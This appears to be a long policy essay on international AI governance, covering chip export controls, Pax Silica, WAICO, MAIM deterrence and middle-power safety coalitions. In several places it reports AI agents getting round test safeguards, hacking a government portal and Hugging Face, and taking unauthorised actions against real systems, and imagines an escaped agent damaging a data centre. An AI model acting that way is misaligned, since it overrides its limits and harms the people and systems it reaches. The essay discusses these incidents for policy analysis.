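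Beijing protected its own chipmakers even when Washington offered Nvidia's H200 chips. This complicates the claim by critics of export controls that the controls push China to make its own chips. It also weakens the case for selling, since a country that refuses American chips won't come to depend on them. Vetting of buyers was weak, which would have mattered more if the trade had been larger. New York Times reporters visited the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

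### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers had less need for H200s at home while they could rent newer chips in Southeast Asia. Before the latest controls, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports both figures.

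In mid-November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this route. BIS (2026) wants limits on remote access to match those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions, which took effect on 19 November:

- Anyone who sends controlled chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will supply significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world.
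- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, in one data centre or a linked group.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports.

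The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This limit is strict, because at typical efficiency 750 H100s would need about ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which California's AI law begins to apply. A Chinese company could rent just under that number of chips in each of several unlinked data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

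Hidden ownership is a bigger problem. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They opened their case in 2024 and had not finished it when the rule came out, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). An office that needs more than two years to investigate one company will have trouble checking every data centre in the world.

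The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that export law did not cover renting out computing power. BIS also supported a bill that would give it more authority over remote access, which suggests the agency doubted it had enough.

Beijing condemned the rule as a breach of the two countries' understanding and threatened countermeasures, and it has strong ones available. When Trump arrived in Shenzhen that week, China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire before the end of the month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Each new control therefore risks cutting American factories off from some of their materials. After less than a month, it is too early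 to tell whether this one has slowed Chinese developers.

Washington has fewer controls available once a model exists. The November rule deleted the export category for model weights, which Biden's officials had created in January 2025 and nobody had enforced. In June 2026 foreign nationals temporarily lost access to Anthropic models. A suspension like that works much faster than a chip control, but it is a poor tool for a coalition because it shuts out British researchers along with Chinese ones and gives allies a reason to find another supplier.

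### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's own coalition is Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. Representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India joined later. The European Union signed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and The National (2026) counted 24 member countries.

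The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Indian observers disagreed about what their country had joined. Some saw it as a group of chip producers, and others as a club that could cut outsiders off from parts of the supply chain. The State Department has always said that the initiative is about AI. Its officials say the goal is to depend less on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

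So allies do follow, at least as far as signing a declaration, but they haven't agreed to Amodei's bargain. At the June meeting, nearly three dozen countries endorsed a separate text on AI policy that, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), commits them to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". A coalition that wanted to use its lead to improve safety would need its members to promise almost the opposite.

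Singapore's experience may also worry other members. Eleven months after Singapore signed the founding declaration, Washington put it on the list of five countries with a high risk of chip diversion. The Megaspeed case gave Washington a reason to do so, but allies can see that membership does not guarantee access to American chips.

### A joint project like the F-35

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes tying the allies together much more closely through a public-private partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies would train frontier models together. Because frontier AI has so many military uses, he prefers the example of the F-35 fighter to that of CERN, the European physics laboratory to which such ideas are often compared. Allies bought into the F-35 at three levels, which determined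 how much technology they received and how early. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would begin by ordering the next generation of chips in advance. It would build a data centre in the United States, under American security, and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, the partnership would expand and absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might sell their best chips only to it. In the last stage, rivals could use the partnership to monitor each other's AI, as states monitor each other's weapons under arms-control treaties.

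Belfield ranks this allied project against a purely private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he does not claim that they settle the matter. Feasibility deserves more than a seventh of the weight, because the project has to be built before it can have any of the other advantages.

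His best argument is that Washington could hide a training run from Beijing much more easily than from a dozen partners who had to plan and pay for it. With those partners involved, China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and the partners could pass on some of their safety assessments without giving away technology. Fewer competing projects should also mean less corner-cutting, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

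Belfield's argument from cost is weaker now. He expected training to become too expensive for nearly all companies, but the largest cloud companies are still paying for it and will not readily join a government project. Allies would also have little say in such a project. Belfield expects the United States to consult them and then make the decisions, and they could leave if they objected. He thinks they could threaten to build a rival project but doubts the threat would be credible, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection.

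### Would the leader slow down?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the strategy runs against America's own security interests even if the entente stays ahead. He says nobody knows how to control AI that is smarter than people, so a country that wins the race to build it may simply be the first to lose control of it. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, also attacks the entente, calling Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. It would not trust Trump's armed forces with such power.

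Tegmark's objection is strong against a coalition that never slows down, and weaker against one that uses its lead to stop and solve the control problem, as it is meant to. But the strategy doesn't oblige the leader to stop, and without a rule requiring a pause, "lead first, then slow down" is a plan to race. Trump can cite the fear of China catching up however long the lead is. Congress could remove some of the temptation to keep racing by writing into law a waiting period that gets longer as the measured lead grows.

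### Deterrence by sabotage

China could also try to stop the coalition from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that any great power would act to prevent a rival from building AI that could dominate it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

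Under MAIM, a state watches its rival's projects and threatens to disable any aimed at dominance. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as having an insider spoil a training run. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. Since each side expects this, neither tries for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the standoff already exists in outline. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining the steps to each other in advance and building large data centres far from cities.

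Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's AI projects. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that intelligence agencies could miss a dangerous project or panic over a harmless one, and noted that DeepSeek had surprised American observers. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that a frontier project employs thousands of people, uses enormous amounts of power and leaks information through phones and office chat. Data centres are hard to hide, but a breakthrough in algorithms could happen inside one without any change visible from outside.

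Others worry about escalation, including the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who argued that threats to attack data centres would make a crisis more dangerous. Supporters of such threats reply that states would try covert sabotage first and would rarely have to carry out a believable threat. But if the rival has copies of its model elsewhere, covert sabotage only delays it, and the attacker would then have to strike again or use more violent means.

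The hardest problem is deciding what should trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the race to superintelligence, has argued that the proposal lacks a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that nuclear deterrence also had vague red lines, and they suggest fully automated AI research as a trigger. But companies are approaching that point gradually, as METR's findings on Anthropic suggest, and no clear event will mark when research stops depending on people, whereas nuclear states could at least tell whether a bomb had gone off.

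MAIM is more convincing as a warning to the coalition than as a plan for stability. If its premise is right, the military superiority that Amodei wanted in 2024 would provoke sabotage. The incident channel would also be more valuable, because an escaped AI agent that damaged a Chinese data centre would look like the attack Beijing had been expecting.

### China's own coalition

China offers other countries a different bargain, in which they get more access to AI and don't have to keep it from anyone. It led a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and more than 140 states co-sponsored the resolution. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

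Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua also names Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African states among the founders. Chinese state media reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of the month. The total has since reached 38.

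China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). Klerk, a Russian business site, reported that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. It is unclear whether enough states have ratified the agreement for it to be in force. WAICO has already held its first summit, in Beijing, where Iran called for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

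Beijing can meet half of that request. Chinese companies publish strong open models, which a university in Tanzania can download, adapt and keep, whatever Washington or Beijing decides later. That is an advantage after June's suspension at Anthropic, but it is also dangerous because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to help terrorists. Computing power is harder to share because China is short of advanced chips itself.

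WAICO's agreement promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but the organisation's announced work is mostly about spreading the technology. Neither its members nor Pax Silica's have agreed to limit frontier models. WAICO is more than the club of China's friends that American critics may call it. Brazil and Indonesia have no need to choose a side, and Washington now requires licences for advanced chips going to either country. If those licences are slow to arrive, China's offer will look better to them.

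## Building a coalition of middle powers

A country outside the two great powers can join Pax Silica, WAICO or, like Kazakhstan, both. It can also organise with others in the same position. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made the best-known case for this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He argued that the old rules-based order was over and that middle powers negotiate from weakness when they negotiate alone with a great power. He wanted them to form different coalitions for different problems. AI was a small part of the speech, but he said democracies should cooperate on it to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

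### Three appeals in ten weeks

On 21 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal during the UN General Assembly's main week. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories: 21 leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. It cites AI systems that had recently got round test safeguards and entered real systems without permission, and it makes three requests:

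1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution, whose form the call leaves open.

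The first request is oddly addressed, because only a government can make testing mandatory and the signatories did not promise to do so.

Support grew to 30 countries and the Commission by 22 October, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, 'Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü' toplantısına katıldı* (2026). On 28 October Støre and Stubb held the first follow-up meeting online. The Turkish foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, proposed that the international network of safety institutes open to every willing country and that countries recognise each other's safety assessments. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reported that leaders from 31 countries took part and that experts from interested states will study possible next steps.

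The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had not signed in September. On 9 November he held his own meeting, which produced the Paris call. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups as signatories. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or xAI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the British and Japanese prime ministers and Bessent, the American treasury secretary, also took part, but the declaration does not list their countries.

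| Country | September call, at launch | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| France | – | Signed |
| Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Kenya and seven others | Signed | – |
| United Kingdom, Japan | – | Took part |
| United States | – | Treasury secretary took part |
| China, India, South Korea, Brazil | – | – |

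The Paris call is more specific than the September one. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. According to ABC Color, governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. Developers committed to having a way to interrupt their models. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

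On 1 December, a day after Amodei's second essay on pacing, several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety around a meeting of digital ministers. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to promote such an agreement "with one voice", and his government had already proposed requiring outside evaluators in frontier laboratories. His French colleague, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety is other regions' business, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. But the ministers did not issue a joint text, and Germany's minister, Karsten Wildberger, talked about catching up with the leading developers, as UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reported.

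Britain's absence from the September list stands out because its AI Security Institute has the testing expertise that the call asks for. Britain and the United States had also stayed out of the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which 58 countries including China signed, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). Britain has since moved closer to the organisers. On 12 November its AI minister agreed with his Norwegian counterpart to share methods for testing advanced models and to look for ways their countries' initiatives could support each other. The agreement, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office), also covers computing and defence.

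### A narrow aim and a group large enough to pursue it

None of these texts yet obliges a state to do anything by a given date. To go further, a coalition would need an aim narrow enough for its members to pursue by themselves. Shared incident reporting is the best candidate among the September requests, because the signatories can start without anyone else's permission. When OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government portal, Australia could have sent the other members the network addresses within a day. Testing models before release depends on access that companies can refuse, and a new institution depends on the whole UN.

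The next step is to find the smallest group that gains even if nobody else joins. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1973 that in many situations nobody gains by holding back alone, but a large enough group does, even while outsiders take advantage of its restraint.

Suppose the members set up a joint testing centre that costs $65 million a year, roughly what Britain budgets for its own institute. Each member pays an equal share and gets $5 million worth of warnings and advice that it couldn't get alone. With ten members, each pays $6.5 million, which is more than the benefit is worth. With 13 they break even, and with 20 each pays $3.25 million for a net gain of $1.75 million. Twenty countries could therefore start at once and let the rest join later.

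The minimum size of a coalition depends on its aim. A testing centre needs enough members who pay for it. A condition on selling AI depends on how much of the companies' revenue comes from the members, so Germany counts for far more than Iceland. A ban on exporting a component works only if every country that makes a substitute joins, though there may be only two or three such countries.

Pooling leverage also means sharing the cost of retaliation. If Washington responds to a joint rule with tariffs on Canadian cars, Canada will leave unless the other members respond together or compensate it. Since 2023, the EU has had a law that allows joint countermeasures when another country puts economic pressure on one of its members. Canada, Norway and Australia have no such protection.

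Members of a coalition don't all need the same strengths. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends that middle powers team up with partners whose strengths complement their own instead of pursuing an independence in AI that they can't attain. In a coalition for safety, Britain could test models while Germany supplied customers and Norway hosted data centres.

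### What twenty jurisdictions already require

A coalition could move faster if its members already had similar laws. To find out whether they do, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 19 countries and territories and the EU as they stood on 30 July. It defines a middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but influences how others use models through its market, regional weight or rules. France and Canada qualify because, on published estimates, Mistral and Cohere have not trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's law begins to apply.

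The researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills and coded each relevant provision separately. They looked for four things:

- duties to assess the gravest risks
- ways of evaluating models and verifying the results
- prohibitions, and means of detecting breaches
- reporting of serious incidents.

They also recorded every case where they confirmed that no rule existed, which a list of existing laws would leave out. Local experts helped check the findings.

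Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven cover all four, but only five have more than one provision in each. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three quarters of the binding laws and regulations don't define general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions' provisions have converged in form but not in strength.

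Prohibitions have the same weakness. They target uses of an AI system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so officials have to wait for misuse before they can act. Almost no body that evaluates models has the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction in the study outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. The September signatories were therefore asking companies for a kind of testing that hardly any middle power requires.

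The study is a working paper, and it counts provisions without measuring how well anyone enforces them. A short, clear duty may do more than five vague ones. The study still gives a coalition a practical place to start. Each member could adopt the same definitions and give its own institute the right to test a model and delay its sale, without waiting for an international agreement. Kenya and Nigeria are already drafting provider duties that are among the most demanding in the sample.

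### What is a market worth?

Market access is the strongest lever the coalition's members control by themselves. They could let a company sell AI in their countries only if it gave outside evaluators access to its most capable models and reported escapes within a day. These requirements should also cover models the company uses only internally.

Suppose a company has revenue of $60 billion a year, a quarter of it from the coalition's countries, and keeps 40% after paying to run its models for customers. The coalition's market then brings it $15 billion in revenue and $6 billion in profit. If the company releases one major model a year, it can compare that $6 billion with the cost of the rule.

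| What the rule costs the company | Profit lost per year |
|---|---|
| Staff and documents for the evaluators | $0.2 billion |
| A three-month delay in the coalition's countries, with sales there down by a fifth meanwhile | $0.3 billion |
| A three-month delay everywhere, with all sales down by a fifth meanwhile | $1.2 billion |
| The same worldwide delay, and a tenth of customers elsewhere leave for a rival | About $3 billion |

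On these figures, the company complies in every case. It would leave the coalition's market only if the rule cost it more than $6 billion a year, a third of the $18 billion it earns elsewhere. A smaller coalition has much less power. If it accounted for only 5% of revenue, the company would lose $1.2 billion by leaving, and a worldwide delay would cost it at least that much.

The company will also consider whether the coalition would carry out its threat. If it puts the chance of exclusion at 40%, its expected loss from refusing falls to $2.4 billion, and it will refuse a rule that costs $3 billion. It has some reason to doubt the threat, because exclusion would hurt the coalition too. Customers pay $15 billion for the company's models, and if the models are worth $22 billion to them, exclusion costs them $7 billion, more than it costs the company. A good substitute reduces that loss, so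 the threat is more credible when the coalition has its own models or a rival company agrees to the terms.

A more serious limit is that the coalition has less leverage over companies that think they are close to superintelligence. If coming first were worth $1 trillion to a company, a delay that reduced its chance of doing so by one percentage point would have an expected cost of $10 billion, or 20 months of profit from the coalition's market. The coalition's leverage may therefore be enough to secure testing and incident reports but not to slow a company that believes it is about to win.

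Researchers also disagree about whether rules in one market change what a company does elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe two positions. Skeptics argue that European data-protection law spread because companies rebuilt their systems to comply and had no reason to keep a second version, whereas an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and add the European paperwork only for European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive. This reply is convincing for changes made during training, but it doesn't cover a waiting period, which a company can observe in one market and ignore in the next.

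Chinese developers would feel less of this pressure because people can download their open models for free, and a sales ban would cost them little revenue. The US government could then complain that a rule written for everyone mainly affects American companies. Members could partly answer this complaint by applying the same tests to any open model that their hospitals, banks or public offices want to use.

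### What retaliation to expect

The United States has already warned against the strongest use of this lever. Andrew Puzder, its ambassador to the EU, said in September that the United States would not let others regulate its companies so heavily that they could not beat China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists possible responses, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms for cloud services, pressure through security alliances and tariffs on semiconductors.

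Canada faced US pressure alone in June 2025, when Trump broke off trade talks over its tax on large digital companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU has held out longer. It fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million that December, and the US responded with visa bans on a former EU commissioner and several campaigners. These cases concern laws that aren't about AI, but they suggest that a large market can withstand pressure that a single country can't.

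Public purchasing is a less provocative way to use a market, because a government that refuses to buy untested models leaves private customers free to choose. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, according to Brookings, though only a small part is spent on AI. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but Brookings thinks security exceptions could cover a policy based on performance and reciprocity. A test that companies from any country can pass would fit that description better than a preference for European suppliers.

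### Chipmaking tools, minerals and energy

The Netherlands, which signed both calls, can refuse export licences for ASML's lithography machines, but this power is hard to use. A ban would first hit the chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that buy the machines, while machines already installed would keep running as long as they received parts and servicing. The machines also need a light source that ASML makes in San Diego, so Washington could respond by cutting off ASML's supplies.

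South Korea, the main producer of fast memory, signed neither call and is not in the coalition. It relies on American troops for protection from North Korea, so withholding chips from American companies would be a great risk.

Brookings advises against using any of these positions to apply pressure, because that would bring about the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It treats mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint. This is sensible, because Washington might hesitate to cut off chips to Europe if it thought the Netherlands could delay spare parts, but an open threat to delay them would give it a reason to cut off the chips.

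Minerals are a weaker tool. Canada and Australia mine materials that chipmakers need, but China refines most of the world's rare earths, so a Western embargo would mainly increase dependence on China. New mines and refineries take years to build.

Energy gives more practical influence. Norway and Canada have plenty of hydropower, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gas, sunshine and money. Such countries can attach conditions when they approve a large data centre, such as requiring the operator to report how many chips it runs and who rents them. If only one country does this, developers will build in another, so hosts would need to agree on common terms. The United States can still refuse licences for the chips a data centre needs. The UAE is especially exposed to this because it's the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American project to build huge data centres.

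### Testing and convening

Britain's AI Security Institute gives the coalition a way to exert influence that hardly threatens anyone. According to Schwab and colleagues, the institute reported in July that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten test runs. At the Paris meeting, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the institute's expertise, and Japan's Sanae Takaichi pointed to the work of Japan's own institute. Libnanews also reports that Takaichi said countries could supervise models in different ways. Japan may therefore share test results but reject common rules.

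Retaliation here would come mainly from the companies, which could stop giving British testers voluntary access. Withdrawing access would be harder to justify if 20 governments relied on the same test results, particularly if those governments refused to buy untested models.

Britain can also bring governments together, as it did at Bletchley Park. Aspen Digital says it has "immense convening power" as a moderator despite its limits in AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham has said he will put AI high on the agenda. The G20 includes both great powers, so it is a better place to seek their support than another European meeting. However, consensus there is hard to reach, and a great power can refuse to come, as the United States did when it boycotted South Africa's G20 summit in 2025.

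Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, supplied the political argument and signed both calls. The country also has its own AI developer, Cohere, and a leading safety researcher, Yoshua Bengio. But it sends most of its exports to the United States, so it is better placed to propose terms than to be the first to enforce them.

### Leaving room for the great powers

A coalition can reward the companies it influences, but it can't protect them from a competitor that ignores its rules, so it eventually needs the United States and China. The September and Paris calls remain open to new signatories, and Bessent's presence in Paris suggests that the US government is at least willing to listen.

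An open invitation also needs terms that the United States could accept. Trump objects to worldwide regulation and to any limit that would put America behind China. A rule that applied the same tests to American and Chinese models would meet his objection about China. Fidan's idea of mutual recognition might help with his objection to worldwide regulation, since an American model that had passed an equivalent test at home would not need another in every member country. The coalition would have to check that the tests were equivalent. The White House Accord, for instance, lets each company decide what counts as a pass.

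The coalition also shouldn't weaken its text in advance to attract a government that may never sign. The Paris declaration of February 2025 endorsed open, inclusive and ethical AI, and the United States and the United Kingdom still didn't sign it. It makes more sense for the governments that are ready to agree on firm terms and let the great powers join one part at a time, perhaps beginning with incident reports.

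### Would they stay together?

Brookings makes the most detailed case for collective influence. It argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea together have enough capital, technology, industrial data and customers to keep real choices, though none can match a great power alone. It proposes that they pool expensive facilities, share access according to what each country contributes, and decide large spending by a supermajority so that no single member can block the rest. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) promoted a related plan by Bengio and researchers from Canada and Europe to develop advanced AI jointly by pooling computing infrastructure, data and talent.

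This case for a coalition is mainly about avoiding dependence and only partly about safety. Brookings proposes spending several hundred billion dollars, mostly on AI for factories and public infrastructure, where it thinks middle powers can still compete with American companies. A coalition could succeed at that without making frontier models safer, and its members might then oppose limits that affected their own industry. Still, having trustworthy alternatives would make it easier for the coalition to threaten a market ban.

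The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers can restrain frontier developers at all. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered, that international agreements cannot bind an American government that insists on controlling its own AI industry, and that technology rules no longer spread quietly abroad now that more politicians pay attention. He also expects middle powers to grow weaker, because they suffer AI's disruptions but earn little from it. He would rather they governed how people use AI within their borders.

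Leicht is right that a middle power can't order an American laboratory to stop training. But the EU's powers over the most general models took effect in August as planned, even though it delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that officials in Brussels hoped for a global deal after the American midterm elections. Questioning a company is a much weaker measure than banning its sales, so this weakens Leicht's argument without refuting it. His advice to concentrate on use also leaves out the danger that most worries the September signatories, since an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can reach a hospital in Oslo that never bought the model.

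Diverging interests may be a greater obstacle to a coalition than weakness. Chatham House says that middle powers do not generally pool resources to gain leverage over the great powers, and describes the UAE's alignment with Washington as a choice made from strength. Hass (2025) argues in *US China AI competition Southeast Asia will need to strike a balance* that Southeast Asian countries are better off caught in the middle than tied to one side. Poorer countries want access to AI at least as much as protection from it, which probably explains why the September call includes a promise not to widen the gap between countries.

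Europe is divided too, with member states competing to host seven large computing centres. At their first long discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November, EU leaders talked mostly about investment, including some €30 billion for those centres, and they will return to governance only in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

However, members can cooperate on one task without having the same interests. The UAE, Kenya and Germany want different things from AI, but each benefits from hearing within a day that an AI agent is attacking hospitals. This is another reason to keep the coalition's aim narrow and leave out industrial policy.

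Washington may try to stop middle powers from cooperating at all. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Brookings thinks China's WAICO was the immediate target but notes that the wording is broad enough to cover a middle-power project. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. Singapore, Australia and the European Commission support both Pax Silica and the September call, so a broad reading of the rule would affect them first.

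A middle-power coalition's dependence on American models is the hardest doubt to answer. Washington could punish the coalition with another order like the one that cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June. Brookings suggests shared reserves of chips, contracts that let customers move their data to another supplier, and open models as a fallback. None of these would replace the best American models, and much of the new capacity would depend on American chips. For example, Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

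Fallbacks only have to keep essential services running until the two sides settle. A hospital that can switch to a model six months older will manage much better than one that has to go back to paper. Until members have tested switching, they would be wise to use access to their market as leverage only for modest demands, such as incident reports and access for evaluators, which cost a company far less than losing its customers.

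## Choosing or reforming an international institution

The September call for UN members to explore a new international institution didn't specify what the institution would do. Its design should depend on its purpose. If the US and China disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, they need a panel of scientists both governments trust. Such a panel won't help if they agree on the danger but doubt each other's promises, in which case they need inspectors.

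### Seven jobs

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models by what each body would do. The table gives one or two precedents for each model. Its last two columns, which are not from the review, apply the models to the present rivalry.

| Model and function | Precedent | What it needs from the great powers | How it fails |
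|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus: establish the facts | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Data from their companies | Experts split, or governments ignore them |
| Political consensus: agree on aims and norms | G20, UN climate conferences | Attendance and a signature | The text is too vague for anyone to break |
| Coordination: align national rules | International Civil Aviation Organization | Domestic rules to align | Companies move to the laxest country |
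| Enforcement: check standards or restrictions | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Access for inspectors, acceptance of penalties | A great power keeps inspectors out |
| Stabilisation: respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Fast and honest warnings | Governments hide the incident |
| Joint research | CERN | Money, chips and staff | Secrets leak, or the host takes control |
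| Distribution: share benefits and access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Funds, chips and models | Donors lose interest, or dangerous abilities spread |

One body can do several of these jobs. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they don't divert it to weapons, so a poor country gets this help in return for letting inspectors in.

Governments don't always need a new organisation. They can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or give an existing body more to do. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who propose new institutions often cite decades-old ones and forget how much has changed since. States now tend to extend existing institutions and sign non-binding agreements instead of writing treaties.

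### The UN's forty experts

The UN already has a body for establishing the facts about AI. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to the UN record of the meeting. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, selected the members from more than 2,600 candidates, AP (2026) reported. Two members are American and two are Chinese. Yoshua Bengio is a co-chair.

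The panel summarises existing research and has no power to make rules. The American delegate nevertheless said that Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. A more reasonable worry is that agreed facts can be used to argue for a treaty. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later.

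The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. According to the report, safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* notes that the report also cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. On those estimates, an institution that includes both countries would cover 90% of that computing power.

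On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, Bengio describes a combination that researchers had long warned could lead people to lose control of AI: agents with the wrong goal, enough ability to act on it and surroundings that let them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable systems could be stopped.

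The UN's AI panel reports every year, while the IPCC, one of its models, takes six to seven years over an assessment, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summary. Their involvement makes the result harder for them to disown. Governments have no such role in the AI panel's work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, while richer ones fought any channel for political influence. They settled on a vague resolution that left out how the panel would set its own rules.

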